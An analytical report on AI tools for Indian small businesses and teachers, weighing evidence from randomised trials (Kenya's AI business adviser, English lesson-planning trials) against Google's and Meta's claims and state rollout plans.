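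In May 2026 Meta launched an assistant that replies to customers for small Indian firms that sell through WhatsApp. It answers routine questions, recommends products and books appointments in Indian languages, and the owner can take over a chat, according to Business Today's *WhatsApp launches AI-powered customer support for small businesses in India* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Business AI on WhatsApp for Small Businesses in India* (2026) promotes the assistant to firms that miss questions after closing time or at busy hours. It also mentions early successes among users, but these are weak evidence because Meta sells the product and chose the examples.

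Better evidence comes from online retail. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of shoppers and products on a large cross-border platform. The platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including search, product descriptions and customer questions. Some uses had no effect on sales, while the most effective, a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, raised sales by 16.3%. Smaller and newer sellers gained more than established ones.

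Those sellers already had a platform that brought them shoppers, handled payment and settled disputes. The kurta workshop has no such platform, and a chatbot can't help it until someone asks a question. Couture, Faber, Gu and Liu (2021) studied a Chinese programme that brought online trading and delivery to villages, and found little gain in rural producers' incomes. Most of the benefit went to a minority of villagers who used it to shop.

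Wider markets also bring more competition. When mobile phones spread along the Kerala coast, fishermen learned about boat builders further away, and Jensen and Miller (2018) found that the better builders grew while many of the worse ones closed. A shop in Chennai that can search easily may well choose a supplier in Tiruppur, a garment centre in its own state, over one in Jaipur. If every workshop gets a well-written listing, buyers will go back to comparing price, quality and reliability.

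Some Indian firms have reached new customers with simpler help that didn't use AI. Women's World Banking (2026), a nonprofit that promotes women's access to finance, gave women entrepreneurs training and digital tools. It reports that they made better use of marketing platforms to reach customers beyond their local markets, and that more of them took part in trade fairs. Buyers at a fair can feel the cloth and meet the seller, which helps build trust.

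### Returns, contributions and who pays for a mistake

Suppose the kurta workshop sells Rs 1.2 crore a year, well above the level at which it must register for GST. Because its turnover is under Rs 5 crore, it can file returns quarterly while paying the tax monthly. With 12 workers it normally has to contribute to the state health insurance scheme, known as ESI, but it is below the 20-worker threshold for the compulsory provident fund. Its main recurring duties look roughly like this:

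| Duty | Usual deadline | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report sales invoices (form GSTR-1) | 13th of the month after the quarter | Read the invoices, check buyers' tax numbers, fill in the form |
| Pay GST for the first two months of a quarter | 25th of the following month | Estimate the amount and remind the owner |
| File the summary return and pay the balance (form GSTR-3B) | 22nd or 24th of the month after the quarter, depending on the state | Match purchase bills with suppliers' reports |
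| Pay ESI contributions | 15th of the following month | Calculate them from wages and draft the file |
| Keep wage and attendance records | All year | Turn voice notes or photographs into entries |

An assistant probably saves the most money by matching purchase bills. Say the workshop sells Rs 30 lakh of kurtas in a quarter at 5% GST, so it charges its customers Rs 1,50,000 in tax. It can subtract the Rs 1,10,000 of GST it paid on cloth and other supplies, leaving Rs 40,000 to pay. If one cloth supplier forgets to report a bill with Rs 20,000 of tax, the workshop can't claim that credit yet and has to pay Rs 60,000. An assistant can spot the gap and draft a message to the supplier, so the workshop can claim the credit in a later return.

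Reading the bills is harder to automate safely than it looks. If the workshop has 300 bills with five entries each, a model that reads 99% of entries correctly will get about 15 wrong. Ordinary software can catch many of these errors by checking that price times tax rate equals the tax on the bill. A sensible design would use the language model to read and explain, and leave the arithmetic to fixed rules.

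The rules also change. In September 2025 the GST rate on a Rs 1,500 kurta fell from 12% to 5%, and that November four new labour codes replaced 29 older laws. A model that relies only on its training data may give the old rate as if it were current. The assistant needs to look up the current rule and show the owner the passage it used.

When the assistant gets something wrong, the owner is liable. Under section 48 of the Central GST Act, the registered business stays responsible for the accuracy of a return even if a tax practitioner filed it, and using software gives the owner no more protection. A workshop that underpays by Rs 20,000 and settles the shortfall six months late owes the tax, about Rs 1,800 in interest at 18% a year, and possibly a penalty. It could try to recover the money from the software's supplier, but the terms of service usually limit such claims, whereas a local accountant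 who made the same mistake would at least risk losing a client.

Promises to customers carry a similar risk. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Indian courts needn't follow that decision, but a workshop that refuses to honour a discount its AI assistant offered will still anger the customer.

### What the government already offers

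Any tool from The/Nudge will compete with public services or build on them. The GST portal is free and already fills in parts of a return from invoices that firms have reported. GeM has a chatbot that works by voice and text in several Indian languages. The Open Network for Digital Commerce, a government-backed system, lets a seller who lists products through one app appear in others. The MSME ministry has a scheme worth about Rs 277 crore to bring five lakh micro and small firms onto that network. The scheme is worth twice the Google grant but covers only one of the grant's three aims, and it comes to some Rs 5,500 (about $60) a firm.

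In January 2026, the think tank NITI Aayog recommended a broader service in a report on merging overlapping MSME schemes. Firms would use chatbots, dashboards and phones to get information on schemes, compliance, finance and markets from a central AI-powered portal. Those topics cover all three aims of the Google grant, but the portal still appears to be only a recommendation. If the government builds it, The/Nudge could supply some of the parts, or could find that it has spent its money on a duplicate.

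A different chatbot connected with NITI Aayog is further along. On 20 November 2026, Microsoft India and its partner Samhita–Collective Good Foundation unveiled a multilingual assistant at an event with NITI Aayog's innovation arm. The assistant supports firms after a 60-day course in using AI. Business Today's *Microsoft to help 3,000 Indian MSMEs adopt AI in 60 days* (2026) says the course will reach 3,000 MSMEs in four regions. Makhana Mornings' *Microsoft's India MSME AI programme adds a chatbot* (2026) points out that the 3,000 are firms in the course, not chatbot users, and that the partners have given no timetable for a wider release.

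### How many firms use AI now

The most useful survey figure leaves out the smallest firms. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), using surveys the bank conducted for it, found that an average of about 20% of formal firms with more than five employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot in their business, compared with 34% in the United States. India's own rate could be quite different from the average. The bank also found that larger, more capable firms were the main adopters, and that the most common reasons firms gave for not using AI were a lack of knowledge and high costs.

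A survey of such firms leaves out the one-person businesses that make up most Indian MSMEs. In the government's 2023–24 survey, which included them, about 27% of businesses used the internet for business. That share has probably risen since, but it suggests that well under 20% of all Indian MSMEs use AI, unless owners are using chatbots on their personal phones without thinking of it as business use.

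Google's figures look far more positive. Outlook Business' *AI Could Add Over $490 Bn to India's MSMEs; Here's How* describes a survey of 3,249 MSMEs in a report that Google released with the India SME Forum, an industry body. About 66% of the firms said digital tools had helped them enter new markets, and nearly 60% reported double-digit revenue growth after adopting them. These answers concern digital technology in general, including the advertising that Google sells. India's economy grows by roughly 8–10% a year before adjusting for inflation, so an ordinary firm would expect revenue growth of about 10% anyway. The report's 30–35% rise in profitability from AI is a projection.

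### The Kenyan trial

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran the first well-known randomised trial of AI business advice, with 640 small business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). About half got free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers had told the model about Kenyan businesses so that it would suggest a local savings group rather than venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions. The other owners got a standard business training guide, which almost none of them seem to have used.

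The researchers combined revenue and profits into one index, followed it for two months, and found no detectable effect on average. They had planned in advance to compare owners who had been doing better than the median with those who had been doing worse. Performance rose by about 15% among the stronger owners and fell by about 8% among the weaker ones. The version published later, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a fall of nearly 10% among the weaker owners.

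The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. The weaker owners' decline was 0.09 standard deviations (a unit for how much firms differ from one another), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.15. The stronger owners' improvement was 0.19, but its interval ran from –0.02 to 0.38, so there may have been no improvement.

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers trained a model to guess from the questions whether an owner was strong or weak, and it did no better than chance. But the two groups followed different advice. Among weaker owners without the AI adviser, about 39% mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners who had it. Stronger owners picked more specific ideas, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet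 café or finding another source of power for blackouts.

A discount could do this much damage because it cuts the profit on each sale. A shop that buys an item for Rs 80 and sells it for Rs 100 makes Rs 20. If it cuts the price to Rs 90, it makes Rs 10 and has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

This explanation is tentative because the researchers looked for it after seeing the results. Two months is also short, and some of the advertising might have paid off later. The typical owner in the trial was 26, with a college degree and a year-old business, unlike most Indian shopkeepers. The result is probably more worrying for India because even these owners often chose badly, although an older grocer may be less inclined to trust a chatbot's advice on prices.

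### Trials since then

Studies of office work had led people to expect the opposite pattern. *AI for social good*, Marsheck's review for J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials on poverty, describes several in which AI helped the weaker workers most, including studies of management consultants and customer support agents. A support agent can often use a suggested reply as it stands, but a shop owner has to decide which of two dozen suggestions to try, and the model has very little information about the shop.

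Marsheck also reports a better result from the Czech Republic, where profits grew at small and mid-sized firms that received AI training, compared with similar firms. Marsheck doesn't say by how much. The result appears to come from a trial that Pereira-Lopez and colleagues registered as *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (2025). They invited 112 firms to workshops on using ChatGPT and other tools for marketing, sales and finance, and left 56 without a programme. They registered the trial two months after the workshops ended, so it is harder to be sure they chose their measures of success in advance.

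In another trial in the review, new sellers on a Chinese shopping site earned more when an AI tool used their sales data to choose training materials for them. The trial compared them with sellers who were offered no training, so the gain may have come from the training itself rather than the AI's choices.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) describes a trial with 52 students, of whom 36 practised with AI. Those who used AI scored 67.6% on a final business plan, compared with 60.5% for the others, a barely statistically significant difference. The trial didn't measure revenue, and a business with a good plan can still fail to attract customers.

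There still seems to be no published trial of an AI adviser for Indian shopkeepers. *Market Development vs. Product Development*, the nearest trial on markets, compares ways of helping women's businesses in India grow. It is run by the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, measures sales, profits and orders from other businesses, and will have results in 2027. A trial of AI advice in India is practical. J-PAL describes a year-long randomised trial of phone-based financial training in Bangalore and Indore, among borrowers who ran textile shops, fruit stalls and tailoring businesses.

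### When a good average hides losses

A donor could see the Kenyan pattern as a success. If an owner with monthly profits of Rs 10,000 loses 10% and another with Rs 40,000 gains 15%, the programme has raised their combined profits by 10%, from Rs 50,000 to Rs 55,000. But the poorer owner has Rs 1,000 less to live on each month.

Usage figures wouldn't reveal the problem either. In Kenya, the adviser hurt the weaker owners, yet 88% of them tried it and sent it about 19 messages each, slightly more than the stronger owners did. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns donors that data on engagement can't show whether anyone's life has improved.

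In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the Kenyan trial's researchers suggest preventing such losses by giving the model the firm's own accounts, warning owners about steps that would reduce their margins, and passing big decisions to a person. These ideas are sensible, but the trial didn't test them. A newer model would probably ask better questions before recommending a discount, but that also needs to be tested in a trial.

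Local languages and voice should let more people use an AI assistant, which matters a great deal in India, but it isn't yet clear whether they raise profits. IPA is testing voice lessons and a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania. What looks like the same study, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), is registered to end on 31 December 2026. In Pakistan, J-PAL's *AI Saathi* is a pilot of an AI adviser for women who can't read. It has 200 clients in four groups of 50, which is enough to show whether they use the adviser but too few to detect anything smaller than a very large change in profits.

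The case for human support is stronger, though most of the evidence comes from programmes without AI. In a trial with women entrepreneurs in Ethiopia, more than three-quarters started a business course, whether on an app or in person, but only 22% finished the app version, compared with 71% of those taught in person. People can also help each other check what a model writes. *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in Maryland where 14 people reviewed their AI-written business plans in groups, using software that linked each claim to what the owner had typed. They looked for errors, such as a wrong price or an invented product, that could lose an owner a loan. The study was too small to show whether the groups' plans did any better with lenders.

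Small firms may also benefit from AI that does a job instead of giving advice about it. Anderson and McKenzie (2022) randomly gave Nigerian firms either business training, a consultant, or a specialist who did some of their bookkeeping or marketing. The specialists improved business practices more than training did, and did at least as well as the consultants at about half the cost. A tool that finds the kurta workshop's missing cloth bill does work more like the specialist's, and the owner doesn't need good judgement about business strategy to benefit from it.

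## What does the teacher training teach, and how is it reaching schools?

The teacher training is already open to anyone online, unlike The/Nudge's tools for small firms. In the Google AI Educator Series, teachers learn to use Google's Gemini and Gemini Notebook for tasks such as planning lessons, designing tests and writing to parents. Google has reached agreements with several Indian states, and Maharashtra alone plans to train more than 400,000 teachers. However, neither Google nor the states seem to have published how many Indian teachers have enrolled, finished a session or used what they learned in class.

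### Inside a 15-minute session

Google lists 26 sessions in the American version of the series. Three are introductions for everyone, 11 are for schools, and 12 are for colleges and universities. A school teacher can choose from these 14:

| Level | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Introductions to Gemini, to Gemini Notebook and to "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it) |
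| Up to grade 2 | Adapting materials to pupils' needs; evaluating resources and claims |
| Grades 3–5 | Helping pupils understand what they read; "remixing" material to gain deeper insights |
| Grades 6–8 | Creating a lesson plan and materials; designing assessments that show how pupils think |
| Grades 9–12 | Building inquiry skills; designing problems that need critical thinking |
| Administration | Drafting messages to parents; using test data to plan teaching; coaching |

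Gemini Notebook answers questions about documents the user uploads and can turn them into summaries or audio. Many of the course materials still call it NotebookLM. Google dropped that name this year, as Jordan School District in Utah told its teachers.

The Indian version has the same format, according to Google's May course page, *The AI skills you need, delivered the way you need them*. School sessions last 10–15 minutes and college sessions 30–45 minutes, and teachers can take them in any order. Google says it is developing the Indian course with local partners, so some examples may differ from the American ones.

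Google's guide for in-person trainers divides the 15-minute school session into five parts. The trainer spends two minutes on a problem teachers have, such as a lack of time to prepare texts at different reading levels, two on a tool that might solve it, and two demonstrating the tool live. Teachers then get five minutes to try it on a topic of their own and four minutes for a quiz. Teachers who pass earn a digital badge, which they can post on LinkedIn.

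In five minutes, a teacher can get a first draft from Gemini but has little time to read it properly. The badge depends on the quiz, so a teacher can earn one without anyone looking at the lesson plan.

### Planning one lesson

One of the sessions for grades 6–8, Google's *Create a lesson plan and supporting materials*, uses the example of a seventh-grade English lesson on judging online information. The teacher opens Gemini and chooses Canvas, which puts an editable document next to the chat. Google then supplies a formula for the prompt, called P.A.R.T.S.:

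- persona, meaning who the teacher is or what role the AI should take
- aim
- recipients, here the class
- theme, meaning the style or tone
- structure, meaning the format of the result

The sample prompt is for an engaging lesson plan with three invented sources about an energy drink: a viral post claiming the drink is dangerous, a neutral scientific summary, and a biased press release from the manufacturer. Gemini also writes a worksheet that guides pupils through checking the claims.

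Next, the teacher highlights the press release and tells Gemini to make its bias harder to spot, with technical-sounding ingredients and a quote from a "sponsored" expert. A menu beside the text offers changes of length and tone. Teachers then repeat the steps with a subject of their own and think about how the plan would help their pupils judge information. (The practice instructions also mention finding a concept that pupils struggle to visualize, which looks like a leftover from a different session.)

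The formula is useful mainly because it makes teachers supply details. A teacher in Nagpur might add that the lesson lasts 35 minutes, that the pupils read English slowly, and that the worksheet has to fit on a blackboard because the school has no printer. Without these details, Gemini may well produce a lesson that needs a printer and a laptop for each child.

This is a good lesson for pupils, who have to compare sources that disagree, but Google's written instructions don't include a step where the teacher checks Gemini's claims. The neutral summary needs the most care because pupils will use it to judge the other two sources. If Gemini gets the safe limit for caffeine wrong, even a pupil who reasons perfectly will reach the wrong answer. A teacher could check the two or three figures in the summary against a textbook or the food regulator's website in a few minutes.

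Google does deal with errors elsewhere. In its guide, Google tells trainers to show how they "talk back" to Gemini to fix mistakes, which helps once a teacher has noticed a mistake. Google for Education's *Generative AI for Educators with Gemini* (2025), a longer course, has units on evaluating Gemini's output and on responsible use, but a teacher with 15 minutes to spare is less likely to take it.

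The guide is stricter about pupils' data. Trainers must remind teachers in every session never to enter information that could identify a pupil. Teachers who follow the written lesson-planning session by themselves don't get this reminder. They hardly need it for that session's energy drink exercise, which doesn't require pupils' names, but it matters a lot in the sessions on test data and messages to parents. A teacher should enter "Pupil 4 scored 12 out of 50 on fractions" and keep the list of names on paper. Leaving out names may not be enough in a small school, where a phrase like "the boy who joined from Pune in August" identifies one child. The introductory session on Gemini may cover how to protect pupils' data, but teachers can skip it because the sessions have no fixed order.

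### From London to Maharashtra

Google released the first American sessions on 13 May 2026 and announced the Indian version less than a week later. The Morung Express' *Google partners with governments, UNICEF for AI education push in India* named the first partners as Maharashtra, Chhattisgarh, Assam, the union territory of Ladakh and the Punjab School Education Board. No Indian sessions were available at that point. On its Indian course page, Google promised the first ones "later in 2026", along with events around the country to prepare people to train other teachers.

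Maharashtra soon set the largest published target. On 19 June its school education department signed a letter of intent with Google to train more than four lakh (400,000) teachers in government and government-aided schools over the 18 months to December 2027. According to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers* (2026), the programme will start with selected master trainers, who will then train other teachers. It will offer materials in Marathi, Hindi and English and give teachers "secure digital identities", presumably accounts for the course and Google's tools. A letter of intent usually doesn't bind either side to carry out the plan.

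To reach four lakh teachers in 18 months, the state must train about 22,000 a month, or 730 a day including holidays. A thousand master trainers can do this if each teaches ten groups of 40. But a trainer who has spent a day or two with Gemini may struggle when a teacher asks why it has produced nonsense, and trainers will pass on any errors in what they learned to hundreds of others.

The state's education minister, Dadaji Bhuse, said the programme would place no financial burden on the state because Google is providing the training free. *Maharashtra signs Letter of Intent with Google for digital technology training* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster News On AIR, gives the same target and timetable. The training will still take up teachers' time. If four lakh teachers each took all 14 of the 15-minute school sessions, they would spend 14 lakh hours in total, or one lakh hours if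 each took only one session.

### September and October

Around Teachers' Day (5 September), Google held online and in-person training sessions across India. In the Google post *Empowering teachers to unlock their creativity*, Khosla (2026) reports that most of the teachers the company had consulted wanted AI to help them find new, creative ways to teach. They also asked for dedicated training, and some worried that technology could weaken their connection with pupils. Khosla doesn't say how many teachers Google consulted or how many came to the sessions.

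Bihar's chief minister, Samrat Choudhary, announced the state's agreement with Google at a Teachers' Day ceremony, but Free Press Journal didn't report a deadline or how many teachers would be trained. Choudhary also named Microsoft and the Indian company Sarvam AI as partners in the state's AI plans.

Assam's plan was more concrete. The state signed agreements with six organisations that month, according to Careers360's *Assam govt signs MoUs with 6 organisations for introducing AI*, and Google's part was to give teachers AI tools and digital skills. The Sentinel's *Assam launches three-year Google-backed AI training series for teachers from tomorrow* described a programme for teachers of Classes 6 to 12. Live online workshops were due to start on 18 September for 18 districts and on 24 September for the other 17. Interested teachers had to register themselves, but the state's school programme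 also told district officials to "ensure their participation", so attendance would be a poor measure of interest where officials took that instruction seriously.

Hindustan Times reported that Sikkim's agreement in early October was mainly about higher education, so the state's lecturers will presumably take the longer college sessions. Madhya Pradesh and the Ministry of Skill Development joined in the mid-October expansion. The ministry had already worked with Google on turning a university in Meerut into what Google's *Building the Future of Learning* calls India's first AI-enabled state university, but the ministry's role in the teacher training is less clear.

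Two other Google education efforts are easy to confuse with the series. Nagaland signed an agreement with Google on school education on 28 August, with an investment of more than Rs 10 crore, according to ThePrint's *Nagaland govt signs MoU with Google for school education* (2026), but it may not include this course. The national curriculum body NCERT and Google for Education scheduled a separate online training for 12 to 15 October. Jagran Josh's *NCERT To Launch 4-Day Online Training For Teachers On Effective Communication* (2026) lists its subjects as AI communication tools, scheduling, managing digital resources and online collaboration. Adding up attendance at all these events would count some teachers twice.

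### Six languages

The October expansion mattered most for teachers in states without an agreement, because the new self-paced course let them start without waiting for a workshop. The course started in English, and Nayak said versions in Hindi, Marathi, Telugu, Assamese, Odia and Punjabi were due by the end of October. It is unclear whether Google met that deadline. In May Google had promised the six languages within the programme's first year, so versions released several months after October would still meet that commitment.

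Any delay matters most in Maharashtra. By late October, four of the state's 18 months had passed, and teachers who prefer Marathi still had no self-paced version in that language. Master trainers could have taught in Marathi, but teachers working alone had to use English.

Four of the languages match the first partners: Marathi for Maharashtra, Assamese for Assam, Punjabi for Punjab, and Hindi for Chhattisgarh. Hindi also suits Bihar and Madhya Pradesh. The list includes Telugu and Odia, but neither is the main language of any named state partner, so Google may expect agreements in Andhra Pradesh, Telangana or Odisha. The list leaves out Bengali and Tamil, two of India's most widely spoken languages, and Nepali, the main language of Sikkim.

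Gemini is available in more languages than the course. Its voice assistant, Gemini Live, supports over 25 Indian languages and dialects, according to Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (July 2026). A teacher in Kolkata can therefore follow the course's English instructions and ask Gemini for a lesson in Bengali. This works only for teachers who read English comfortably.

Some of the course will not suit Indian schools even when translated. Teachnet's *Google AI educator Series launched*, written for Irish teachers, warns that the series was first designed for Americans and that some of its terms may be unfamiliar. The energy drink lesson would translate easily, but a WhatsApp message promoting a miracle cure for diabetes might be a more useful example for Indian pupils.

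### India and the wider programme

India was one of the first two countries in the series, and its plan differs from the American one mainly because it relies on state governments. Google made the American course with ISTE+ASCD, a nonprofit for educators, and opened it from the start to all six million American school and college teachers. It planned to release new American sessions monthly from September. *Start the year AI-ready with the Google AI Educator Series* (Magiera, 2026) promotes badges that take less than 15 minutes to earn.

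Some American states have given teachers a practical reason to take part. Illinois teachers can submit their badges for credit towards professional development hours, according to *Google AI Educator Series*, a page from IDEA, a state association for digital education. Missouri is offering the series along with access to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook, according to Missouri DESE's *Missouri Education Agencies Partner with Google to Provide Free AI Training*. The Indian reports don't mention any similar credit, which might persuade busy teachers more than a badge they can post on LinkedIn.

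Google.org made its $4 million commitment to Digital Promise at the United Nations General Assembly, according to Johnson. Google had already worked with the nonprofit on a framework for evaluating AI tools in education that draws on more than 50 independent experts. Divided among the six million American teachers, the $4 million would come to about 67 cents each, too little for much in-person training but enough that it could pay for a good deal of publicity and support.

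Australia followed in November. Its modules take 15–30 minutes, according to *Australian teachers lead the way* (Harte, 2026), so the longest are twice as long as an Indian school session. The modules cover the same two tools and lead to small digital certificates called "micro-credentials".

### An assistant for school workshops

A separate project, ATL Saathi (*saathi* is Hindi for companion), helps teachers in charge of Atal Tinkering Labs. The labs have electronics kits, 3D printers and robotics parts for pupils in Classes 6 to 12, but the teacher may never have wired a circuit. *Empowering India’s next generation of innovators with ATL Saathi* (Ajjarapu and Dhar, 2026) describes a Gemini-based web application that helps such teachers prepare. Google built it with the Atal Innovation Mission, the government body that runs the labs, and began a pilot in July.

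The application offers summaries, infographics, short videos and quizzes in place of long training videos for 12 core modules of the labs' curriculum. It also plans projects for ten modules. The teacher can request ideas that suit a class or enter an idea from the pupils. For example, if a group wants an alarm that rings when the school's water tank is full, the teacher types this in and Gemini produces assembly instructions, a wiring diagram and safety precautions. The assistant was first available in eight languages.

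The project planner is more ambitious and riskier. The summaries come from existing training material, which an expert can check once for all schools, but Gemini has to write the alarm instructions from scratch, and a teacher who doesn't know electronics can't easily tell whether they are right. Connecting a 5-volt sensor wrongly usually ruins a cheap component. If the pupils also want to switch off the pump, which runs on mains electricity, a mistake could kill someone. Ajjarapu and Dhar don't report testing how often the instructions are correct. A sensible pilot would have electronics teachers check a few hundred of them before Google adds more schools.

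The pilot covers only 100 schools. About 10,000 had a lab in October 2025, according to Press Information Bureau's *From Classrooms to Creation Labs* (2025). Those labs had involved more than 1.1 crore pupils, or about 1,100 each, so 100 typical labs would serve about 1.1 lakh. Google wants to reach all 10,000 eventually but has given no timetable beyond the first 100, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils AI Initiatives Across Education & Health At I/O Connect India* (2026). The government was also setting up another 50,000 labs. If it finishes them all, the pilot schools will have about one lab in 600.

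### One crore teachers, and schools without internet

Google says it wants to support every school teacher and college or university lecturer in India. The education ministry's school census, UDISE+, counted about 1.01 crore school teachers in 2024–25, and colleges and universities employ around 16 lakh more. Maharashtra's target is about 4% of the country's school teachers, which is still a large number for one state to train in a year and a half.

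The same census found that 64.7% of India's 14.7 lakh schools had a computer and 63.5% had an internet connection, which left more than five lakh schools without internet. Those schools probably employ less than 36% of the teachers, because they are likely to be smaller on average. But a school with one computer in the head teacher's office counts as having a computer, and the internet figure doesn't show whether the connection is fast enough to use.

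Google is designing the Indian training for mobile phones. That should work for most of the course, because teachers mainly learn to prepare lessons, which they can do at home. A teacher can plan the energy drink lesson on a phone in the evening and copy the three sources onto a blackboard the next day, so pupils don't need devices. The Canvas session is less suited to a phone, because Google's instructions tell the teacher to highlight text in a document that opens to the right of the chat. ATL Saathi is a desktop application, so a lab needs a working computer and internet access to use it.

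About 100,000 of India's schools have only one teacher, according to the census. American teachers can take a session together over lunch, but a teacher alone with five classes has no colleague to ask for help and nobody to watch the children during a session. These teachers might gain the most from help with planning, but they seem the least likely to get to a workshop.

### Enrolled, finished, used

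Maharashtra hasn't defined what a "trained" teacher is. It could mean someone who registered, attended a workshop, or earned a badge. One badge takes 15 minutes, and all 14 school sessions take three and a half hours. Google says the course is aligned with India's National Education Policy, which expects teachers to do at least 50 hours of professional development a year. One session is 0.5% of that, and the full set is 7%.

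Many more teachers could register for the training than use it. Suppose, using invented shares, that 60% of Maharashtra's four lakh teachers register, half of those earn a badge, and a third of the badge holders still use Gemini to plan lessons two months later. The state could report 2,40,000 teachers enrolled, while 1,20,000 had finished a session and 40,000 had changed how they prepare. In-person workshops may lose fewer people than the self-paced course, as happened with the Ethiopian business training, though a business course is much longer than one of these sessions.

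Google says its years of digital training have helped over a million Indian teachers build new skills, but that total covers older programmes and doesn't separate teachers who attended from those who finished. For the new series, the published Indian figures are targets or numbers of places: four lakh teachers in Maharashtra, 35 districts in Assam and, for ATL Saathi, 100 schools.

UNICEF may produce better data from a related programme. Google.org is funding it for three years to support schools in India, Brazil, Pakistan and Kenya, partly by training teachers to use Gemini and Gemini Notebook, and UNICEF will publish yearly reports on how well the work is going. Those reports won't cover the state programmes, but Maharashtra could measure its own cheaply by phoning a random sample of 1,000 registered teachers two months after their training and asking to see the last lesson they planned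 with Gemini. If most of them answered, the state could estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share of teachers who use it.

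## Does training teachers to use AI improve teaching?

For a short course on Gemini to help pupils, teachers have to finish it and keep using Gemini afterwards. Gemini then has to save them time or improve their lessons, in ways that lead pupils to learn more. There is good evidence that AI saves teachers some planning time, at least in England. The evidence that pupils learn more when their teachers use AI is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of the Google AI Educator Series, which is less than seven months old, so similar programmes are the best guide.

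### A quarter to a third less planning

In December 2023 the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that pays for trials in schools, and the Hg Foundation commissioned a randomised trial of ChatGPT for planning science lessons. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on 259 teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 schools. The trial randomly assigned schools to have these teachers either use ChatGPT for ten weeks, with an online guide, or avoid generative AI. Over the last five weeks, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the other group's 81.5. Expert reviewers who didn't know how teachers had made the materials saw no difference in quality. Most teachers in the ChatGPT group used it for only one or two parts of a lesson, such as writing a quiz.

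Models have improved greatly since then, but the next trial found no larger saving as a share of planning time. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports on a trial of a tool that Oak National Academy, a public body, built around England's national curriculum. The trial involved 464 teachers in 108 schools, according to the foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. In autumn 2025, teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 who had Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation. That was 49 minutes, or 24%, less than the three hours and 19 minutes spent by the comparison group, who could use any other AI tool. The Aila group's materials were no worse.

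The 49-minute saving is hard to interpret because teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week. If those lessons needed an average amount of planning, they would have taken up about 14 of the comparison group's 199 minutes, so Aila could have saved at most about 14 minutes. Perhaps teachers used it for the lessons that take longest to plan, such as those on unfamiliar topics. But they recorded their own hours in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so some may have reported less planning because they expected to do less. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

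Use fell during both trials. Although 81% of the Aila group tried it at least once, fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. So getting teachers to try Gemini once, as Google's course does, is easier than getting them to keep using it or to change how they teach.

The Education Endowment Foundation will run a trial much closer to Google's course, described in *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. From February to May 2027, some departments in colleges in England for 16- to 19-year-olds will get a short digital guide to Microsoft Copilot, while the rest carry on with whatever AI they already use. The trial will test the effect of the guidance rather than of Copilot itself. That is the right question for India too, since any Indian teacher with a phone can already open Gemini without taking a course.

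### Why surveys give bigger numbers

People who estimate how much time they save report far larger savings. Google's *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back* describes a six-month Gemini pilot with 100 teachers. Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant* reports what about 60 teachers told Oak before the trial. Forrester, a research firm, asked school managers about time savings in a commissioned study of Google's tools. For *Shiksha Copilot*, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) surveyed teachers in Karnataka, India, before and after giving them an AI lesson planner.

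| Tool | Source of the estimate | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Randomised trial, science lessons only | 25 minutes |
| Aila | Randomised trial | 49 minutes |
| Shiksha Copilot | 406 teachers, surveyed before and after | 2 hours |
| Aila | About 60 teachers in Oak's own research | 3.5 hours |
| Gemini or NotebookLM | 81 school IT and administrative managers | Over 4 hours |
| Gemini | 100 teachers in Google's pilot | 10 hours |

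The two Aila figures are the most informative because they concern the same tool. Teachers thought they saved 3.5 hours, which is more than the comparison group in the later trial spent on all their planning. Google mentions no comparison group for its ten-hour figure. That figure is three times the planning time of the Aila trial's comparison group, though the Northern Irish teachers also used Gemini for letters to parents, risk assessments and other paperwork.

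Teachers who report how much time AI saved them have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and they tend to guess too high. They remember the worksheet that appeared in seconds better than the half-hour they spent fixing another one. They also count work they would never have done by hand. One teacher in Google's pilot used AI to turn curriculum material into revision podcasts, which might save five hours compared with recording them, but few teachers would have recorded them. Teachers who join a pilot are also often keen on the technology to begin with.

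Google for Education's *Gemini Pilot*, a guide for schools that want to run their own study, suggests asking how much time teachers save and surveying them before, during and after the study. Comparing the same teachers over time is better than asking only at the end, but workloads rise and fall over a school year. A survey that starts just before exams and ends after them can show a saving even if the software made no difference.

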